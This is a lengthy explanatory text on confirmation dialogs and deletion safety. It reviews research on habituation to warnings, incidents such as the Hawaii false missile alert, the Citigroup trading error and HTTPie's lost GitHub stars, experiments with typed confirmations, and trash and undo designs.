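
The dialog was badly designed for either kind of error because it used the same words for tests and live alerts and did not show the text of the message. If the officer had meant to run a test but picked the wrong menu item, the question would have looked exactly as expected. A dialog that read "Send a LIVE missile warning to every phone in Hawaii?" would have had a good chance of catching that slip.

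A more vivid confirmation question would probably not have caught the mistake. An officer who believes a missile is minutes away wants to send the warning to every phone in Hawaii, and such a question might only make the task seem more urgent. To help, the dialog would have needed information the officer lacked, such as a notice that a drill was in progress. The software could have shown that notice only if somebody had entered the drill beforehand.

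The other officers in the room did have that information, because they had heard the word "exercise" and understood that there was no attack. But the agency did not require anyone to check with a colleague before sending an alert. McGinnis (2018) said in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the FCC, that a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert. This seems likely, provided that the second officer made their own judgement instead of just trusting the person at the terminal.

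According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, the final report's recommendations included approval by a second person, separate systems for tests and live alerts, and more specific wording in the confirmation prompt. Separate systems and better wording mainly protect against the slip the governor had described, while approval by a second person protects against what the officer apparently did.

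The alert also weakens the argument that people will take a dialog seriously if the action is rare and severe. Real missile alerts are rare, but Hawaii had been running drills for months, and officers saw the same question when they sent a test. Hawaii has since required two officers to validate every transmission, including tests. Because they will approve far more tests than real alerts, the second approval could become as routine as the first.

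## Why people stop reading repeated warnings

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation and regard it as one of the simplest forms of learning. Habituation is one of the main reasons a dialog that catches errors in its first week may catch very few a year later.

Even organisms without a brain habituate. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when something touches it. Closing them for every raindrop would interfere with photosynthesis. After repeated touches, the leaflets reopen and stop closing. Similarly, a person who carefully read every identical dialog would lose time.

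### Habituation, fatigue and deliberate ignoring

In habituation, the response to a signal declines as the signal is repeated, and recovers at least partly if the signal stops for a while. According to *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, the decline eventually levels off. It is faster when the signal is more frequent, and becomes faster still after several rounds of decline and recovery. An office worker back from a two-week holiday may therefore read the delete dialogs on her first morning, but stop reading them sooner than she did when the software was new.

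Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain the decline in attention with a theory from neuroscience. The first time someone sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and then automatically compares later warnings with that model. The person pays less attention to warnings that match, but attention returns when something has changed. Because people don't consciously choose to do this, telling them to read more carefully may not help much.

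The effect people often call "warning fatigue" is habituation rather than tiredness. The standard definition of habituation by Rankin and colleagues (2009), quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes any decline in response caused by tired senses or muscles. Researchers can tell the two apart by showing something new, which restores a habituated person's response but not a tired person's.

People also ignore warnings deliberately. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever she makes toast may hear it and decide to carry on eating. Security researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect, and it can be a sensible response to warnings that are nearly always false. A new alarm sound might regain the attention of someone who had stopped noticing the old one, but someone who ignores the alarm deliberately would have no new reason to worry unless it also gave fewer false alarms.

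### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues studied how habituation develops by scanning the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five days. Each person saw 260 images in about 15 minutes, 160 of them showing security warnings and the rest showing ordinary software. Participants rated how serious each warning was, which gave them a reason to look at it. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, the points where their gaze rested.

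The study used 40 different warnings and showed each one four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or growing in size. The study also included 20 new software images every day to separate habituation from a general loss of concentration.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on this experiment, describes a sharp drop in both brain activity and eye fixations by the second viewing. The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight by about 0.37 fixations, too little to make up for the decline.

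Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention but didn't stop it. Within a session, people made about 0.31 fewer eye fixations on an unchanging warning with each repetition, and about 0.20 fewer on a changing one. Attention to the changing warnings recovered no better overnight.

These results are good evidence that habituation to warnings happens quickly and over several days. They are weaker evidence that it causes errors. People don't normally see 160 warnings in a quarter of an hour at work, and the people in the scanner had no decision to make. Paying less attention to a familiar warning can also be harmless, since someone may recognise it at a glance and press Cancel.

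### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to see what people do in practice. For three working weeks, 102 students visited an app store on their own Android phones, installed three apps a day and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but told the students it belonged to someone else.

Before each installation, a warning listed what the app wanted permission to do. More than a third of the warnings included one of four dangerous permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling browsing data. The researchers told the students not to install apps that asked for any of these, and the students had to pass a quiz on the four permissions before they began. On average, the students saw fewer than five warnings a day, which is much closer to the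 rate in ordinary life than the rate in the scanner experiment.

For 55 of the students, the warning always looked the same. They rejected 87 per cent of the dangerous apps at first, but only 55 per cent by the end of the third week. The other 47 students saw a warning that kept changing among 16 designs, half of them animated. Their rejection rate also started at 87 per cent, but fell only to 76 per cent.

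In the study's statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds that a student would reject a dangerous app by about 2.7 per cent with the unchanging design and about 1.2 per cent with the changing one. Each student saw about 70 warnings, so these small reductions added up. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejection were about twice as high. Habituation theory predicts such a recovery, although the evidence for it here was weaker.

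Afterwards, the students rated their concern about the four dangerous permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. Many of them had evidently accepted permissions that worried them when they thought about it.

Crying wolf may explain part of the decline, because no student was harmed by installing a dangerous app. But that was true of both groups, and the decline was 32 percentage points with unchanging warnings and 11 with changing ones. The 21-point difference is hard to explain as a reasoned decision, since a new colour or animation gives no information about whether the app is safe. Either habituation or crying wolf could explain the remaining 11 points.

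Changing the design is a promising remedy, but the experiment lasted only three weeks, and by the end students who saw changing warnings were still accepting about a quarter of the dangerous apps. Changing the design also conflicts with the common aim of making interfaces look the same everywhere so that people can find the button they want. A delete dialog that moved its buttons each time might attract more attention but also cause new slips.

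### Habits that spread between windows

If consistent design makes all of a program's windows look alike, people who have learned to dismiss the unimportant ones may also dismiss an important one the first time they see it.

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. At some point, a different message appeared instead. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture, before they had seen any notifications, and the others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

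The message that looked most like the score notification was a request to share the user's location. Participants who had dismissed 14 notifications had 2.6 times the odds of accepting it, which means acceptance rose from about 25 to 46 per cent. They also answered about 1.1 seconds sooner. Acceptance rose less for a request to install a browser extension, which looked fairly similar. It did not rise significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet that could run code.

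To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Those who saw it after 14 notifications dismissed it no faster than those who saw it at the start. If people dismissed repeated warnings faster because they were tired or impatient, those who saw the duck later should have dismissed it faster too.

The experiment is fairly convincing about the location request, but less convincing that similarity was the cause. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as how they looked, and people sorting pictures of Batman might be suspicious of any request to save a program. Showing the same request in two designs would have been a stronger test. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have become faster because they were absorbed in the task or had learned where to click.

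*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the situation in which it developed. Someone who ignores every dialog in her email program might still read one in her accounting program, especially if the two look different.

People can carry the habit of dismissing one dialog over to others that look like it, so the rarity of a deletion is a weaker reason to rely on a dialog to prevent mistakes. Someone who closes a company account once in five years probably still has a habit of dismissing grey boxes with two buttons. If the account dialog looks like the one for saving a document, she may click through it just as quickly.

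### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company wanted to sell US$58 million of European shares. The order form had one box for value and another for quantity. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box, which created an order for 58 million units of a share index. Each unit was worth more than US$7,600, so the order came to US$444 billion, spread over 349 companies.

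Before sending the order, the trader checked a field that normally showed its total value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Because the price data was missing, the software multiplied the quantity by minus one and displayed −58,000,000. This seemed to be the expected number, and the trader didn't check the other fields, which showed the true value.

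A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The software didn't require the trader to scroll, and offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings. The list also contained some blocks that traders couldn't override, which stopped US$248 billion of the order.

Next, the trader clicked "OK" on a "Final Trade Confirmation", a short table showing 291 orders totalling about US$196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

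A trading program began selling the shares in small portions. About ten minutes later, the trader saw an unexpected position in another system, found the error and cancelled the order. By then Citigroup had sold US$1.4 billion of shares, and several European stock indices had briefly fallen. The company lost US$48 million on the trades, and the two regulators later fined it a total of about £62 million.

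The error began as a slip, because the trader intended the right amount but typed it in the wrong box. The faulty field then made the trader wrongly believe the amount was correct. After that, the trader had a reason to think the warnings were about something minor.

Habituation probably contributed too. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other regulator, describes a November 2020 incident on the same desk. A trader closed the same kind of pop-up without noticing that it revealed a problem with the order, and later said that traders often received it because of issues with market data and price limits. If most of the pop-ups concerned such routine issues, traders had good reason to ignore them and plenty of practice doing so. Neither regulator says why the trader in 2022 clicked through, so we can't separate the two causes.

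Reading the list would have helped, though not as much as it should have. It included 65 blocks, mostly or entirely for individual orders that were far too large. Even one order above US$2 billion makes no sense in a sale of US$58 million. But the PRA found that the warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list. It gave no figure because the data was missing.

The design of the final confirmation is harder to excuse, since it displayed the correct total and very little else. How people respond to a dialog depends heavily on what they have just done. The trader had already checked the amount and dismissed 711 warnings, so another request for approval may have seemed like the last click in a routine.

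Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of an order since 2013, and nobody could override the limit. The London desk had only a warning. After the incident, Citigroup added a fixed limit of US$4 billion in London, which applies whether or not anyone reads the screen.

### Reading when money is at stake

In most experiments on warnings, people lose nothing by clicking the wrong button, so they may read less carefully than they would in real life. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) examined how much this matters.

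A replication of an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether people would notice when a dialog's text suddenly changed and told them to choose "No". After one earlier dialog, 28 of 99 people (28 per cent) chose "No" at the first opportunity. After 20 dialogs, only 14 of 94 (15 per cent) did. The replication found habituation and the same general pattern as the original, but several of the exact figures differed, so it is best not to treat any one percentage as a constant.

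In the main experiment, 1,236 people answered dialogs that asked whether to show them a message. They were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, but lost the whole bonus if they accepted an unknown one. The rest had no bonus. Afterwards, the researchers paid the full amount to everyone who collected it.

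The smaller bonus reduced the share of wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, and the larger one by about 14. Seeing 20 routine dialogs instead of one before the first unknown message raised that share by about 16 points, so the threat of losing half a dollar roughly cancelled the effect of repetition.

Habituation may be automatic, but people seem able to partly overcome it and read more carefully when they know they will lose something by clicking wrong. Actually losing money had a much weaker effect. People who lost a larger bonus made only slightly more correct choices afterwards (a correlation of 0.13).

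It is unclear how far this applies to deletion. The participants' whole task was to answer dialogs, and the instructions specified what to look for and what they could lose. At work, a dialog interrupts another task, and the person may not realise that this one matters. The Citigroup trader had far more than 50 cents at stake, but apparently did not connect that risk with the window on the screen.

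### Browser warnings that many people heed

Laboratory studies can make it seem that people ignore nearly all warnings. In one by Krol and colleagues, cited by Vance and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports more encouraging results from real browsing, using data from more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed. When the browser warned that a site might install harmful software or steal passwords, people continued to the site about a tenth of the time in Firefox and about a quarter of the time in Chrome.

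Results were more mixed for warnings about a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. People continued past about a third of these warnings in Firefox, but 70 per cent in Chrome. As Vance and colleagues note, Akhawe and Felt also found that people were most likely to continue past the most common type of certificate error, and did so fastest. Habituation would predict this, although people may also have learned that these errors were usually harmless.

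Browser warnings about harmful software are right more often than warnings about certificates. A browser warns about harmful software when a site is on a list of known dangers, so most people rarely see these warnings, and they are seldom false. Certificate warnings often appear because the owner of an honest site has made a mistake, such as forgetting to renew the certificate. Firefox remembered users' exceptions for sites by default, so its users may have seen fewer repeated warnings than Chrome users.

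Browser warnings have other advantages over a typical dialog. They fill the whole page, so people can't easily mistake them for a routine notification. They usually appear when the person has done nothing unusual, so they come as a surprise. Leaving is also easy, since another site often has the same information.

Most confirmation dialogs for deletion are more like the certificate warnings, because they appear for every deletion, whether or not it is a mistake. The browser studies suggest that people will heed a warning that is rare, distinctive and usually correct, but these dialogs have none of those qualities.

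### What a needless dialog costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on reading. Suppose that the staff of a small company delete 1,000 items a year, that a dialog appears each time, and that one deletion in 200 is an error. If someone who reads the dialog always catches the error, the number caught is:

errors caught = number of deletions × error rate × share of dialogs read

Five of the 1,000 deletions are errors. If the staff read 80 per cent of the dialogs, they catch four errors on average. In the repeated experiment by Busse and colleagues, 15 per cent of participants noticed the changed instruction after 20 dialogs. If the staff read that share of the dialogs, they catch 0.75 errors on average and miss more than four. They still have to click through all 1,000 dialogs, so the number of clicks per error caught rises from 250 to about 1,333.

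Now suppose the developer adds a dialog to a harmless command, such as taking a label off a task, and staff also use that command 1,000 times a year. They see twice as many dialogs, but the number of serious errors they make stays the same. If the extra dialogs reduce the share they read from 80 to 50 per cent, they catch only 2.5 errors.

| Dialogs a year | Share read | Errors caught, out of 5 | Clicks per error caught |
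|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all for deletions | 80% | 4 | 250 |
| 1,000, all for deletions | 15% | 0.75 | 1,333 |
| 2,000, half for harmless commands | 50% | 2.5 | 800 |

The extra dialogs have made the staff less safe, even though every deletion still has one. The 50 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the figure for an office like this one. The phone experiment can't supply it either, because habituation normally levels off and partly reverses with rest. If the 2.7 per cent decline in the odds continued unchanged for 1,000 warnings, people would end up reading almost none.

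Even a small increase in needless dialogs can waste more time through missed errors than through clicking. If 100 needless dialogs reduce the share read from 80 to 75 per cent, the staff catch 3.75 errors instead of four. If each uncaught error wastes four hours of work, the additional quarter of an error wastes an hour. Clicking through the 100 dialogs at three seconds each takes only five minutes.

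Needless dialogs also make it more reasonable to ignore the rest. If one dialog in 200 catches an error, someone who spends three seconds reading each dialog reads for ten minutes per error caught, which isn't worthwhile if she could restore the deleted item from the bin in one minute. Adding an equal number of dialogs for harmless commands doubles the reading time to 20 minutes, so even a person immune to habituation would have less reason to read them.

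The calculation treats all errors alike, but people are more likely to read a dialog they didn't expect. Once they stop reading the dialogs they expect, they are most likely to miss an error when they meant to delete something but selected the wrong item.

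## Typed names, delays and other forced steps

Someone who has stopped reading confirmation dialogs can still get past one with a click or by pressing Enter. A typed confirmation is supposed to break this habit by requiring more than a click. Having to type the item's name should also make her read it and notice if she has selected the wrong item.

Typing a fixed word such as "DELETE" can interrupt the habit of clicking OK, but it gives the user no reason to look at the item's name, because the word is the same for every item. The interruption may not work for long either. A tester who deletes ten trial databases a day will probably soon type "DELETE" as automatically as she once clicked OK. If the software requires the item's own name instead, she has to look at the name to type it, but she can copy and paste it without reading unless the software blocks pasting.

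Other forced steps involve no typing. Some dialogs keep the confirm button inactive for a few seconds, which gives people time to read but doesn't make them read. Others require a swipe, such as dragging a slider across the screen. A stray tap can't complete a swipe, but a slider marked "Slide to delete" gives the user no more reason to read the item's name than a button does.

Another forced step is a second person's approval, which Hawaii now requires for its alerts. Some hospitals require a colleague to independently check medicines that are especially dangerous in the wrong dose before a nurse gives them. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, an interview study of 11 nurses and 15 designated checkers, found that an area free of distractions would make these checks easier. One participant wanted a more experienced checker. A second approval takes two people's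 time, which is hard to justify for deleting a file.

### Retyping a false publisher's name

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) compared several forced steps in a situation that seemed to put people's own computers at risk. They paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to try three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's site, which appeared to need a new version of Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in. After a fake download, an imitation Windows dialog let people choose whether to install the plug-in.

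Each of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw only one version of it. Some saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft Corporation", while others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros for the o's in "Microsoft".

In the typing version, people who moved the pointer to the install button had to retype the publisher's name before the button would work, and they could not paste it. Anyone who typed "Microsoft" out of habit would have failed, because the text had to match the false spelling. People could cancel at any time without typing.

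Afterwards, the researchers asked people to pick the publisher's name from a list. They counted people as uninformed if they had installed the suspicious software but didn't pick "Miicr0s0ft". The table shows the results for five of the twelve versions.

| Version of the dialog | Installed from the false publisher | Installed from the false publisher and didn't recognise its name | Installed from the real publisher |
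|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 of 87 (51%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Name in yellow on black | 37 of 94 (39%) | 30 of 94 (32%) | 71 of 110 (65%) |
| Name highlighted, five-second delay | 30 of 96 (31%) | 14 of 96 (15%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
| Swipe across the name | 31 of 86 (36%) | 22 of 86 (26%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| Retype the name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 of 96 (8%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

Retyping roughly halved the installations from the false publisher but hardly reduced those from the real one. This suggests that it helped people tell the two apart, and didn't just put them off with extra work. Another version opened a small pop-up that required people to click OK before continuing and asked them to look at the publisher's name. With this version, 53 of 97 people (55 per cent) still installed the suspicious software, so an extra click is apparently a very weak forced step.

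Retyping the name helped people notice that it was false more than it kept them from installing the software. The share who installed the software without recognising the false name fell by 42 percentage points, while the share who installed it fell by only 29. Of the 31 people who retyped the name and installed the software, 23 later picked the false name from the list, compared with 9 of the 53 who installed it from the plain dialog.

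Some of those 23 people may have copied the odd spelling letter by letter and remembered it without suspecting anything. Others probably saw that the name was wrong and carried on. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. That is a mistake in Norman's sense, and making people look harder at the name doesn't correct it.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tried to address the false belief directly. In one version of the dialog, which had no forced step, they added that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. Of the 93 people who saw this version with the false name, 40 installed the software, and only 3 of those had recognised the name. The numbers are small, and the improvement over the plain dialog fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment did not combine the added statement with retyping, though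 that would have been worth testing.

In the second experiment, a game asked 573 people for an extra permission, either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access all the files on their computer. Of those asked for file access, 41 of the 81 who saw the plain dialog granted it, compared with 2 of the 28 who had to retype the permission. But retyping also cut acceptance of the harmless cookie, from 47 of 82 people to 7 of 30. Much of the apparent protection may therefore have come from people who didn't think the game was worth the typing.

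This deterrent effect may matter less for deletion. A person who gives up on deleting an old project usually only leaves clutter behind, though giving up is more serious if a customer has asked the company to erase her data.

In the same experiment, increasing the delay from five seconds to ten reduced acceptance of the harmless and dangerous requests by about the same amount. The extra wait seems to have made people less willing to accept either request, but not to have helped them decide.

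### Forced steps after many repetitions

People in these two experiments saw the forced step once, when it was new. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether it still worked after people were used to it. They asked 872 people to answer as many dialogs as possible in five minutes. For the first half of that time, a status line showed how many dialogs the person had dismissed, and only the "Yes" button worked. Then, as in the replication by Busse and colleagues, the text changed to an instruction to press "No", and pressing it let people finish early.

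With the plain dialog, 14 per cent of people pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61 per cent never pressed it. Printing the instruction in yellow on black raised the first figure only to 15 per cent, though the same cue had worked quite well in the first experiment. This fits Vance and colleagues' finding that people quickly get used to a warning's appearance.

The forced steps did far better. The immediate response rate was 73 per cent among people who had to retype the status line, 58 per cent among those who had to swipe across it, and 59 per cent among those who saw it highlighted and had to wait.

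However, the comparison is biased in favour of retyping. Typing is slow, so people in that group had answered a median of only 6 dialogs when the instruction appeared, compared with 54 in the plain group. A second plain group saw the instruction after 22 dialogs and did no better (13 per cent), so the number of repetitions probably doesn't explain most of the difference, although 22 is still far more than 6.

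A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Harder to Ignore?*, adding groups who saw few dialogs before the change. Without a forced step or other device to attract attention, the share of people who responded fell to about a third when dialogs were repeated more. Some of the devices also lost effect as people got used to them. The two that kept their effect forced people to interact with the changing text itself, by retyping it or swiping across it.

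It makes sense that a delay would lose its effect sooner than retyping. People who have to wait can learn to look at something else until the button works, but they can't retype a changing line correctly without looking at it. Retyping would lose this advantage if the text were a fixed word or if people could paste it. Both experiments also fit the repetition into a few minutes, so they can't show what happens to a typed confirmation after a year of use.

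The forced steps took much longer than plain dialogs, which took about one second. The first retyping took a median of 58 seconds because people had to work out what to do, and later ones settled at about 16. Swiping started at 37 seconds and fell to about 5, and the highlighted dialog with a delay took about 7.

These figures overstate how long typing a name would take, since people in the experiment had to retype a whole sentence. As a rough estimate, an extra 15 seconds per deletion adds up to a little over four hours a year in an office that deletes 1,000 items. If an uncaught error wastes four hours of work, as in the earlier example of the small company, typing makes up for the time it takes once it prevents slightly more than one error a year that an ordinary dialog would have missed. That company made only five errors a year, so it would do better to reserve typing for the few deletions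 that could do serious damage.

### Re-entering a patient's details

Doctors now order most drugs and tests on a computer, sometimes with the wrong patient's record open. This is a description slip, like the accountant's with Hall Ltd, and it has let researchers test forced steps on people doing their real work.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to confirm the patient's identity. The third group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

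To find errors, the researchers searched for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. They checked 223 of these events, and 170 (76 per cent) were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, the hospitals had about 5,200 wrong-patient orders in 2009.

The single click reduced the odds of an error by 16 per cent, and re-entering the patient's details reduced them by 40 per cent. This is strong evidence that a forced step can prevent slips in ordinary work, and that its effect depends heavily on what people have to do. But the measure includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes. The trial can't directly show whether re-entry also prevents unnoticed errors, which are more dangerous.

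A smaller study, *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds a session in Adelman's trial. In the smaller study, clinicians at a hospital in the Bronx had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. If they entered the wrong details, the software let them try again in case they had mistyped, and blocked the order after a second failure. Near misses fell from about six a week to four. This is weaker evidence than Adelman's because it covers only eight weeks and there was no comparable group working without the new step.

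Staff told the researchers that the re-entry prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. If so, the software often didn't need to compare the details, because being asked for them was enough to make the clinician check who the patient was. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds at first, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better.

A short delay may achieve nearly as much. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments that made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent at first and were still 24.8 per cent lower after two years. This can't be compared closely with Adelman's 40 per cent, because the hospitals and methods were different. But the two-year result shows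 that a forced step can keep most of its effect after the novelty has gone.

Clinicians looked at the dialog for 4.2 seconds on average. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one wrong-patient order took nearly 1,300 dialogs, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time. For an individual doctor, the dialogs took only about two minutes a shift, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

The same summary reports that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Yet *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* notes that doctors backed out of about 5 in every 1,000 ordering sessions because they had selected the wrong patient. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a session can include several orders, but they suggest that doctors would have caught many of these errors themselves before placing an order, even without the dialog. Counting cancellations can therefore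 overstate how much a dialog helps.

Re-entry also depends on patients or projects having different details. Hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones. All three have the same initials, gender and age, so a clinician who opened the wrong baby's record could enter the right baby's details and still pass the check. Adelman and colleagues tested names that include the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, and Columbia University reports that these names reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order in intensive care by 36 per cent. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), the US government's guidance on safe health records, recommends re-entry, distinct names or both for newborns. Similarly, typing "website" doesn't protect a company that has two projects with that name in different accounts.

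### How HTTPie lost its stars

HTTPie is a free tool that programmers use to send requests to web services. By early 2022, its GitHub repository was one of the 80 or so most popular public repositories on the site. It had about 54,000 stars, which users give to show approval, and more than 1,000 watchers, who are notified of changes. Its maintainer then erased all the stars and watchers by briefly making the repository private.

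He tells the story in HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars*. He had just hidden an empty profile page on his personal account by making its repository private, and wanted to do the same for the HTTPie organisation. He didn't realise that an organisation's profile repository is called ".github", while a personal account's has the same name as the account. He opened the settings of "httpie/cli", the main project, thinking it was the empty profile repository.

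The confirmation dialog warned that he would permanently lose all the repository's stars and watchers. He had no reason to stop, because the repository he had in mind had none. As he points out, the dialog looked the same for an empty repository as for one with ten years of history.

He mentions only a confirmation box, but he almost certainly typed into it the name of the repository he was about to damage. According to the 2018 help page *Making a private repository public*, GitHub required the name for the opposite change.

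His error was mainly a description slip, since he hid the wrong repository, but it also involved a mistake, the false belief about how GitHub names these repositories. Because of that belief, he didn't know the right name, which is probably why "httpie/cli" didn't alert him. He also says he was on "auto-pilot", because he was repeating something he had just done safely.

The number of stars would have been more useful than a name. He thinks a dialog showing that number would have made him pause, because nobody expects an empty page to have 54,000 stars. He adds that the dialog should give no warning when there is nothing to lose, to avoid wasting people's attention.

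When he saw what had happened, he tried to make the repository public again, but GitHub didn't allow this until it had finished deleting the stars, half an hour later. GitHub then declined to restore them, citing side effects and the cost, even though HTTPie offered to pay. GitHub had previously restored one of its own projects after the same accident.

Within four months, GitHub had redesigned the dialog. According to GitHub's *Setting repository visibility*, the user now clicks to confirm that this is the correct repository, clicks "I have read and understand these effects", and clicks the final button, without typing anything. GitHub still permanently erases the stars and watchers.

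Asking users whether they have the correct repository is an improvement, because HTTPie's maintainer had the wrong one. But he would have thought he had the right one, and a practised user can click three times without reading. In Adelman's trial, clicking to confirm the patient's identity prevented less than half as many errors as re-entering the patient's details.

### Does typing distract from the decision?

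The interface designer Aza Raskin opposed forced typing in *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo* (2007). One of his examples was the online game Guild Wars, where players had to type a character's name to delete it. He argued that people concentrate on the unfamiliar chore and forget to ask whether they want to delete their work, so they still lose it, after more effort and annoyance than an ordinary warning would have caused. He thought designers should let people undo the action instead.

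HTTPie's accident seems to illustrate this objection well. If the maintainer did type "httpie/cli", he had to get every character right, but doing so didn't make him think about what the project was. The objection applies even more to a fixed word, since someone can type "DELETE" correctly while thinking only about the spelling.

The experiments support Raskin less. People who retyped the publisher's name were much better than others at spotting the false one, which would not be expected if typing used up their attention. In the third experiment, retyping led the highest share of people to notice the new instruction. Clinicians who had to re-enter a patient's details made fewer errors than those who only had to click.

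Unlike in HTTPie's case, what people had to type in these studies could alert them to a problem. In the experiments with the false publisher and the changed instruction, people had to type the very text they needed to notice. In the hospitals, clinicians usually knew who their patient was, so a request for the patient's initials could show them that the record on the screen was someone else's. Typing seems to direct attention to whatever people have to type. It helps when that information conflicts with what they believe, and otherwise Raskin is largely right.

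His objection also applies to the 23 people who recognised the false publisher and installed its software anyway. They had evidently paid attention to the name, but it didn't change their decision.

If this explanation is correct, designers should choose carefully what they ask people to type. A dialog could have required HTTPie's maintainer to enter the number of stars he was about to erase, which would have been "0" for the repository he had in mind. For two similar projects, a dialog could ask for the project's name without displaying it, so the user has to recall it. The user might still look it up on the page behind the dialog, but would be less likely to copy it without thinking. These ideas are untested. None of the experiments here involved deleting anything, so the case for typed names in deletion dialogs depends on how closely deleting the wrong project resembles treating the wrong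 patient.

The resemblance holds for slips, but typing a name doesn't correct a false belief, such as the accountant's belief that Hale Ltd had closed its account. A colleague who spoke to the client yesterday could correct it.

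## Two-step deletion and undo

Confirmation dialogs and typing a name to confirm work only before the command runs, and they don't prevent every error. Two-step deletion gives people a chance to correct those errors afterwards.

### Live, hidden and destroyed

In two-step deletion, the delete command hides an item, usually in a trash folder or a list of deleted items, and a restore command brings it back. The software destroys the hidden item when someone gives a second command, such as Empty Trash, or when a timer runs out.

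Google Drive deletes a trashed file "forever" after 30 days, or sooner if the user empties the trash. Before 13 October 2020, files in a user's own trash had no time limit, according to Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions*, a help page from 2012 that has since been updated.

Users of GitLab.com have to ask the support team to shorten the 30-day period, according to GitLab's *Projects API*, the manual for programs that control the service. The "Delete permanently" command therefore matters mainly on servers that companies run themselves.

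| Service | Live to hidden | Hidden to live | Hidden to destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | The owner moves the file to the trash | The owner restores it from the trash | 30 days pass, or the owner empties the trash |
| GitLab.com | An owner deletes the project | An owner restores it | 30 days pass |
| GitLab on a company's own server | An owner deletes the project | An owner restores it | The company's chosen period ends, or an owner orders immediate deletion |
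| GitHub | An owner or administrator deletes the repository | An owner restores it from a list | 90 days pass |

Restoring an item may not bring back everything. A restored GitHub repository loses its team permissions, any files attached to releases, and the labels on its issues. Only paying customers can get help from GitHub's support staff with forked repositories.

"Destroyed" often means only that the user can no longer restore the item without help. Google may be able to recover a file for its owner up to 25 days after it was deleted "forever". GitLab's engineers can sometimes rebuild a project from backups, but their internal instructions, *Deleted Project Restoration*, tell them to plan on four to six days of work with no guarantee of full recovery. The instructions also tell them to refuse unless GitLab caused the loss or someone escalates the request to a manager.

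### Undo messages and delayed commits

Searching the trash is a slow way to reverse a stray tap, so many apps also show a short message with an "Undo" button after a deletion. Android Developers' *Snackbar*, Google's guidance for Android apps, describes a message at the bottom of the screen that disappears after a few seconds. The deletion has already happened when the message appears, and the button reverses it.

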